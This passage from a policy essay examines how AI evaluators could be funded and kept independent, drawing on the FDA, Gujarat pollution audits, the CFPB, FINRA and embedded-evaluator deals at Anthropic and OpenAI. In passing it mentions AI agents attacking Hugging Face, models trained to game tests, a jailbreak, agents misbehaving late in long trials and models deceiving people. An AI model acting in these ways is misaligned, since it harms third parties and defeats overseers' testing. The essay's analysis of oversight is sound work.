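A drug company can't choose another regulator in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a drug before anyone can market it, so companies have to pay its fees or give up the American market. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that these fees paid for about 65% of the agency's work. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how to use the fees. Companies whose fees pay for reviewers receive regular reports on how the agency spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The agency also meets with the industry much more often than with the public.

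AI Now Institute argues that the fees companies pay the FDA make it answerable to the companies it reviews. The fees probably reward speed more than leniency, because a company notices at once if a review is late, while a side effect missed by a hurried reviewer may not appear for years. But patients also gain from quick reviews of good drugs, and the fees pay for reviewers whom Congress might not have funded. AI Now's argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how many bad drugs were approved because of the fees.

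An AI body would face the same temptation. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. If the body's fees depended on finishing its tests by the release date, a tester who found something odd on day 28 would have a reason to write it up as inconclusive.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay inspectors comes from Duflo and colleagues, who changed pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a certified auditor each year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

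As safeguards, the rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, and plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

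The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
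- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings differed most from the re-checks received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants so that the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

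Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter (fine dust) in their smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Some 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

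The new system made auditors much more honest. Across all pollutants, auditors paid by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the new system the figure was about 5%, a fall of roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of their dust readings just under the limit, where only 14% of the re-checks fell.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the pool paid them. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

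Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. When independent teams took new measurements about six months after the last audit visits, pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. Accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

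The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without re-checks a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. A flat fee that was too low would tempt auditors to skip the measurements.

An AI body could copy most of the Gujarat scheme by assigning evaluators to models by lot, paying them the same whatever they found, and having a second team repeat one test in five. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model, so a company could often guess which one would test its model. Repeat tests are also harder to interpret for AI, because two honest teams may disagree about whether a model's answer on virology was dangerous, whereas a second team measuring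 the same smokestack can get nearly the right answer. Paying AI testers to match a second team might therefore teach them to copy that team's habits.

The experiment also does not show how a levy would work, because the central pool held money raised for the study. Plants that had to fund the pool themselves might have lobbied to shrink it.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 crisis and funded it outside annual appropriations. The bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for the money the bureau needs, up to a legal limit, and the Fed transfers it. Lenders argued that this was unconstitutional. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, seven to two, because Congress had specified the money's source and purpose by law.

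That ruling protected the bureau from people outside it. But the bureau gets money only when its director requests it, and by 2025 the acting director was Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office. The administration argued that the bureau could draw only on the Fed's profits and that the Fed had none. Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* reports that the administration suspended the policy after it had almost closed the bureau.

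State attorneys general sued in December 2025 to keep the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) funded, and a federal judge ruled in September 2026 that the bureau must keep its lawful funding (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*). The judge found the attempt to halt the money unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges had issued similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The courts enforced the law, but the states waited about nine months for their ruling. An AI evaluator that lost its funding for that long could lose most of its staff.

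The administration also tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce, which shows that guaranteed funding is of little use if an agency's leaders won't spend it on staff. An appeals court blocked the dismissals in June 2026 by upholding an injunction from March 2025 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*).

Congress can also change the guarantee. In July 2025 it cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Fed by nearly half. The bureau's founders had planned for hostile legislators, but the more immediate danger came from its acting director, Vought. A year after the cut, he told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and urged legislators to restrict its funding and authority further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

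### Donations and endowments

Philanthropists can pay for an evaluator without asking Congress or the companies. They can easily afford a small one, since Wallsten's proposed institute for AI governance research would cost $12 million a year. But a donor who gives yearly grants can stop as easily as a legislature can, and without a public vote. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may also have a financial interest in the evaluator's results.

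An endowment removes most of that pressure because the donor hands over the money at the start. But it has to be large: if the evaluator spends 4% of the fund each year, it needs $250 million to spend $10 million a year and $2.5 billion to spend $100 million. An endowment would also make the trustees very hard to punish for poor work, so they would need outside auditors and a duty to publish their accounts.

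Companies can also give services instead of money. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. The laboratory doesn't judge those companies' products, so the conflict of interest is mild. An evaluator that relied on such credits would be much more vulnerable to pressure, because a company could let the credits lapse after a bad report and the evaluator couldn't use them anywhere else.

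### Separating the money by task

In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed that different people pay for different parts of AI testing. They were responding to Hassabis's plan and to similar ideas under White House review, which were modeled on the financial industry's self-regulator.

Under the proposal, only neutral money from outside the industry would fund the safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay, through an engineering group such as MLCommons, for shared testing tools that make different evaluators' results comparable. Public-interest institutions would run the tests. The proposal suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, with civil rights nonprofits such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. It would also protect funding for assessing effects on privacy and other rights.

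This puts the strictest rule where company money could do the most harm. A company that influenced the definition of "safe" could pass every later test honestly. Company support for shared tools is less dangerous because many evaluators can inspect them, and AI companies have the engineers to build them. But tools determine what testers can see. A tool that stops each trial after an hour won't catch an AI agent that misbehaves after ten. Evaluators would need the right to modify the tools and enough money of their own to do it.

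Companies can influence a body through money when they can choose how much to pay, whom to pay or when to stop. A compulsory levy gives them little influence, because they must pay it whatever the specifications contain. Nguyen and colleagues write that "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the specifications. Read strictly, that goes too far, because it would rule out even a levy and leave only donors and general taxation, which politicians can cut.

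The proposal would also have a company sign a single agreement promising several years of both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. If the company signed for three years and received a bad report in the first, it could not quietly delay the next test while pointing to its generous support for AI safety, because delaying would break the whole agreement, including the funding.

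But a company that didn't mind the publicity could end the tests and save its money. The agreement needs either a penalty larger than the savings or a law that makes the company pay whether or not it cooperates.

### A levy for an AI body

Sunstein suggests that the law might require AI companies to fund his proposed commission, though he calls the idea "not clear". The details of such a requirement would matter a lot, and the cases above suggest what they should be.

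Congress would write a yearly total into law, such as the $100 million that Obernolte proposed for the American centre, and raise it with inflation. The tax authorities would divide the total among all developers above a certain size, in proportion to their AI revenue. A company that withheld its share would owe a tax debt with interest. The money would go straight into the body's account, so a director could not stop the funding by declining to request it, as Vought did at the CFPB. Unlike drug companies with the FDA, developers would not negotiate over how the body spent the money. Outside evaluators would receive flat fees and random assignments, as in Gujarat.

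The law would protect the body from sudden cuts by letting it hold a year's budget in reserve and by delaying any reduction in the levy for at least 12 months. Politicians angry about one test result could still vote for a cut, but the body could finish its current tests and defend itself in public before the money ran out.

The total levy should be a fixed amount, because a levy set as a percentage of revenue gives the body a financial stake in the industry's sales. Suppose three companies have $100 billion in combined AI revenue and pay a 0.1% levy, which raises $100 million. If the body blocks company A's main model and A's revenue halves, A's payment to the body halves too.

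| Company | AI revenue before the block | Levy before | AI revenue after | Levy after, at 0.1% | Levy after, with a fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 billion | $25 million | $33 million |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | $30 billion | $30 million | $40 million |
| C | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 billion | $20 million | $27 million |
| All | $100 billion | $100 million | $75 billion | $75 million | $100 million |

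Under the percentage levy, doing its job cuts the body's income by a quarter. Under a fixed total, its income stays the same because A's rivals cover the difference. The rivals would complain, but they would probably also win some of A's customers.

A levy cannot stop legislators who want to close the body from repealing the 12-month delay and taking the reserve in a single bill. The delay helps mainly against cuts that a committee slips into a yearly budget or an official makes without a vote. It would help less in a country where one party can change any law in a week.

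The president could also dismiss the people in charge and appoint others who would not spend the body's money. Congress could require the body to run a minimum number of tests each year, so that a court could order it to act if it fell short. Appointees loyal to the president might still meet the minimum with easy tests.

Guaranteed funding also has a drawback. Yearly budgets are a crude way to control an agency, but they give legislators a regular chance to punish waste, and a body with guaranteed income could become slow or extravagant before anyone forced it to change. Public accounts and an outside audit would help. Congress could also review the body's total funding every five years, on a date fixed in advance so that a controversial decision could not trigger the review.

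Companies could still influence the body by lobbying over the size of the levy, offering its best testers several times their current salary, or handing over a weaker version of a model than the one they planned to sell. A body with $100 million a year can pay for computers and second opinions, but the money does not give it access to a model that the developer refuses to share.

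## Staff, access to models and freedom to publish

A developer can prevent even a well-funded evaluator from doing its work by refusing to share a model, and a government can do the same by driving out its engineers or holding back its reports. Rules on dismissal and funding mostly protect a body's leaders, who rely on staff to test models. The staff in turn depend on the access developers give them. Anyone who controls the staff, the information or the publications can therefore control the body without changing its board.

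### One finding, from test to publication

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. It covered how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters because a lab whose models help build better ones might soon move too fast for outsiders to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

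The public knows about the difference because METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, read the private version. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

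METR could publish that conclusion, but much of the evidence on the speed-up stayed secret. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster.

This finding survived several stages at which a company or a government could have stopped it.

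| Stage | What a company can do | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Keep it out of the agreed scope | Remove it from the agency's tasks |
| Getting the model | Refuse, or supply a weaker version | Give the test to a more obedient agency |
| Collecting evidence | Restrict interviews and records | Reassign or dismiss the testers |
| Writing the result | Dispute the method until the testers soften their wording | Have a superior rewrite the summary |
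| Clearing the text | Redact it or ask for a delay | Classify it or leave it "under review" |
| After publication | Refuse access next time | Dismiss the head of the agency |

Interference is easiest in the early stages of an evaluation, because a finding that testers never make doesn't have to be suppressed. Readers can see that a redacted report is missing something, but a narrow scope looks like an ordinary decision about priorities.

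Evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. Testing the model alone also cannot reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

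### Pay and the next job

Few people can do this work, and AI companies want to hire them. Mukunda contrasts a researcher earning $1.5 million with a government job paying $150,000. At those rates, the American testing centre's $11 million budget would cover 73 government salaries or seven at the company rate, with almost nothing left for computers. He thinks a government can still compete by offering a mission, prestige and problems that no private employer has. But people who take a 90% pay cut for a mission are likely to leave if that mission changes.

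Many departing staff will go to the companies they used to test. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that she favoured the company while in office, but a tester who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonising a potential employer. Hiring from these companies causes a similar problem, since a recruit may still own shares in her old employer.

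A ban on hiring from industry would leave a body without people who have built a frontier model. A long ban on leaving for industry would put off applicants who already face a large pay cut. A better compromise is to pay departing testers for six months, during which they can't work for any company they tested. That would cost $75,000 for someone earning $150,000 a year, which is cheap if it protects a decision about a product worth billions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out how outside assessors work at the company, includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

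Social ties are harder to regulate than shareholdings. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audited would normally have to withdraw. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't make it easier for staff to criticise their friends.

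### Schedule Policy/Career

American officials who stay in government may also lose their protection from dismissal. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, completed a rule called Schedule Policy/Career. It lets the administration reclassify about 50,000 career civil servants in "policy-influencing" roles and remove that protection. When Mukunda wrote about the rule in late July, opponents were challenging it in court and its survival was uncertain. He warned that an official who found a favoured company's model unsafe could be fired for saying so.

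Supporters of the rule argue that a president can't carry out the policies he was elected on if officials can obstruct them and managers can't easily dismiss poor performers. This argument is reasonable for someone who drafts AI policy, but weak for someone who counts how many of a model's answers would help a user grow a virus. But in a small agency, one engineer may run the test, interpret the result and advise on how to respond, so the government could plausibly call her job policy-influencing.

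Legislators could prevent this by separating the two jobs and stating in law that people who run and report tests do not make policy. Managers could still dismiss them for careless work, but would have to show that it was careless. Without such a law, *Trump v. Slaughter* and the new rule together would let a president replace the head of a regulator, who could then fire the staff who disagreed.

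### The firing of the chief labour statistician

The head of a government agency can lose their job after the agency publishes numbers that a president dislikes. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the figures "rigged" without offering evidence, and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. She had a four-year term, but the law let him remove her before it ended.

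Large revisions occur because the bureau publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then corrects it as more answers arrive. These revisions can look suspicious, but career staff do the calculations, and the commissioner sees the results only when they are nearly finished.

The bureau kept publishing bad news after Trump fired McEntarfer over its jobs numbers. Five weeks later, under an acting head, it reported just 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's figure to a loss. Trump could not easily stop such reports because the staff followed a public method and a calendar fixed long in advance, which would have made a missing or altered report obvious.

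An AI evaluator has much less of this protection. Its methods are still changing, few outsiders can repeat its tests, and nobody expects a result on a particular day. If a president fired its head after a bad result and the agency then published nothing for three months, the public couldn't tell whether officials were suppressing results or had few models to test.

Announcing every test when it begins would help, because readers can tell that a result is missing only if they know the test took place. Suppose one test in five finds a serious problem, and a company blocks all of those results along with one harmless result in ten. Out of 100 tests, it blocks 20 serious results and 8 harmless ones. A reader who knows that the company blocked a result should therefore think there is about a 71% chance (20 out of 28) that it was serious, so blocking it would no longer hide much.

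### How the American testing centre changed

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. By the end of that year, it had published the results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on a named model from each company.

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept some of its work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber and biological dangers. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. The tests had been voluntary from the start, although Mukunda describes a shift to voluntary testing.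 The important change was that the centre now had to promote the companies whose products it tested.

According to Mukunda, much of the centre's technical staff had left by July 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become director, but later in the year the Associated Press found that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had no permanent leader and no new publications.

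None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, because the centre had no statute of its own. The administration didn't have to abolish the centre or openly suppress a result to make them. A law making the centre permanent would stop a president from closing it, but would not bring back the published tests unless it also required the centre to publish them.

### Working inside the companies

While the government's evaluator said less publicly, private evaluators gained more access to the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. The two companies then offered quite different terms.

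Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun work under the new arrangement. Six of them have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

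Anthropic had more power over some of METR's earlier work. Under the old terms, it could block publication of a review released on October 20 or redact anything in it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Yet in November, when it no longer claimed a veto, Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence on the research speed-up. This is probably because the October reviewers had read only one internal document, while the November team had seen far more that was worth hiding. An evaluator with deeper access can reach better conclusions but may have to withhold more of its reasons from the public.

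The scope of Anthropic's redaction right is also unclear. Its announcement describes narrow categories, but METR wrote that for the November assessment the company could redact any non-public information.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are to examine different parts of the company's safety work, while Goodfire studies what happens inside the models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's promise.

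Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that OpenAI limits Transluce's access. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of the requests OpenAI refuses.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's argument about early testing suggests that an outside opinion may matter most for these models. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them, but the public won't.

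Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the project's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers so.

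The rules on talking to employees are a serious weakness. OpenAI approves a list of staff who may speak to Apollo Research's team, and the team must involve the company before any substantial conversation with anyone else. An engineer who thinks her managers are hiding a problem would have to let them know she wanted to discuss it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that assessors also cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

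Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers, but it is part of a government department. It has sometimes published results without naming the products, as in May 2024, when it reported on five models identified only by colours. Withholding the names probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and legislators can still learn from the results what the technology can do. But a hospital choosing between two of those models could not have told from the report which was safer.

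| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who may redact or delay | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic may redact but not veto | Anthropic or METR |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI, within a scope agreed with each | OpenAI may request redactions and delays | OpenAI or the assessor; the first projects are also short |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer | The institute and its department | The developer can withdraw its models, and ministers can change the institute's work |
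| US testing centre | The developer | The centre and the Commerce Department | The developer can withdraw its models, and the administration can change the centre's work |

A developer controls access in every row of the table. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges makes this objection most strongly, arguing that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. He wrote in September, before Anthropic had published its terms, and METR has since publicly contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold. That is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic will continue to give METR access.

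Testing several companies together makes it more awkward for one to withdraw, because its absence from the next round would be conspicuous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could decide which of its non-public information appeared, but none could block the report. A law could go further by making access a condition of selling a frontier model. A developer unhappy with its evaluator could then go to court but couldn't end the tests on its own.

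### Which secrets to keep

Readers may have little reason to believe an evaluator's conclusions if they can't see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for the public to rely on experts' private judgement. For example, a developer may have trained a model to do well on the tests without making it safer. Outsiders need to see the evidence to find mistakes and develop better methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

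But some evidence is dangerous to publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* offers a useful test for when to delay publication. It treats a flaw as a security vulnerability if almost everyone agrees that it is bad, attackers could soon use it, and the developer can fix it. Transluce warns the developer about such flaws before telling the public. Most other problems, such as unreliable behavior or harm to users' wellbeing, belong to a separate category. A report on a working jailbreak should therefore wait while engineers fix the flaw, but a company can't demand the same delay for a report that its model deceives people.

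Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence was partly about safety, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up every lab. The redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. The same reason could justify hiding almost any evidence about how fast the company is progressing, and Anthropic decides when to use it. A better system would let someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a judge with technical advisers, decide disputed redactions.

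The US government has kept more from the public than either company has. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November 2026, reported that officials would not disclose how they planned to test frontier models. They have good reasons to withhold some of this. If the exact questions were public, developers could train their models to pass, and hostile governments could learn which weaknesses worry the National Security Agency. Even a pass mark might be worth withholding if a developer could aim just below it.

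None of those reasons justifies keeping the procedure secret. Officials could publish who may ask a company to delay a release, how long the delay can last, what reasons they must give and how the company can appeal. That information would be useless to a hacker. In its work with Anthropic, METR can at least tell readers that evidence is missing and whether it mattered, but no outside evaluator has a comparable right to describe what the administration is withholding.

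A law could make publication the default and require every exception to have a stated reason from officials, an expiry date and a review by someone outside the agency. In June 2026, such a law would have let the Commerce Department keep the details of the Fable jailbreak secret until Anthropic fixed it, but the department would still have had to publish its reasons for shutting off the model.

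## Private standards bodies, auditors and state regulators

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the head of any federal AI regulator, but he can't dismiss a private standard-setter or a state's attorney general. Several plans from 2026 would give private bodies and state officials much of the oversight of frontier AI.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five large AI companies, which disagree about how strict oversight should be. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a dangerous release, while Google prefers an industry-funded body that certifies developers. OpenAI would enlarge the government's existing testing centre, but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to block a model. Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models in 2023. Meta rejects review before release because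 it thinks even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead.

### How FINRA works

Most of the private plans take as their starting point the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

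Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, and more than 3,000 firms belong to it. Members pay fees based on their revenue, number of staff and trading volume. These fees let FINRA pay its examiners well, but they also mean FINRA earns more when the industry does. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it on FINRA's board, and member firms elect some of the industry governors.

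When FINRA's enforcement staff accuse a firm of breaking a rule, a panel hears the case. It usually consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it, and expulsion normally ends a firm's brokerage business. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can change them or overturn a penalty. The Constitution may require this supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private organisation probably could not put a company out of business without government review.

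A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would therefore need a government supervisor too, which the president would probably control. No statute has ever expressly protected the SEC's members from dismissal, and since *Slaughter* they can't count on the custom that presidents don't fire them. A president could install commissioners who rejected every rule he disliked or reversed every penalty against a favoured company.

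The president would still have less control over a private AI body modeled on FINRA than he has over an ordinary agency. He can't fire a FINRA examiner, and the SEC usually has to publish a proposed rule change and invite comments before imposing it on FINRA. A tester at the AI body could report an alarming result without worrying that the White House would reclassify her job.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a long record of complaints that FINRA is too lenient. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that works with securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG's count may be high because its clients benefit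 when brokers look bad, but it is still hard to defend labeling no firms at all.

Leniency would be a bigger problem in AI because the industry has so few companies. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without much effect on anyone except its owners and customers, but whistleblowers complained that FINRA did little about problem brokers at very large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Nearly every member of an AI body would be a very large firm. If three companies split the body's costs equally, one resignation would also remove a third of its budget.

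### From Google's plan to the September accord

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member, and the board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. At first, established audit firms would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. Such an audit would detect broken commitments, but a developer could pass it by committing to very little.

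Google would also let companies respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the auditor would send the report to FARO confidentially. Fixing problems early is good for safety, but customers and legislators would not learn that there had been any, so they could not tell a careful developer from a careless one that fixed its mistakes each year before the deadline.

Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the plan also influences what lawmakers treat as an AI problem. FARO would handle national security dangers, while existing law would cover most harm from chatbots and other everyday products. There are good reasons to put catastrophes first, but a company that sells chatbots has an interest in which harms FARO covers.

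In July, Demis Hassabis went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposing a standards body that would test models itself instead of checking paperwork. It would choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model is "frontier-class" and revise its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

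Testing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a developer would have to pass them before releasing a frontier model in the United States, whether the model was American or foreign, open or closed. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, which would give an industry-funded board the decision that experts have the weakest claim to make.

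The proposal was popular with people who seldom agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

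Smaller companies were more suspicious. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the leading labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups but not one that is about to catch up with the companies represented on the board.

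Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government. As Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes it, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set its standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, while AI companies were looking for something more predictable than the order that had shut off Fable 5.

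Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled in August because it had too little support within the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. By mid-September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury version in which the body would answer to a Treasury official, so the president could have influenced it by dismissing one person. Even a signed order would have lacked FINRA's main strength, which is that Congress requires brokers to join. A president can't create a similar duty on his own.

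Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

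If the government did not supervise the authority, the president could not give it direct orders. He could still put pressure on it through its founders, who need export licences and want government contracts. If he told three chief executives that a test was too strict, their authority would have trouble keeping the test.

On September 29 the three companies planning the authority signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, as did Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord says that companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour and have an internal team check that monitoring (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should make sure that managers fix any problems.

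These arrangements are sensible, and Meta's signature is notable because its policy statement did not mention outside audits. But the accord creates no legal duties, so a company that hired a lenient auditor would break no rule. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the job done.

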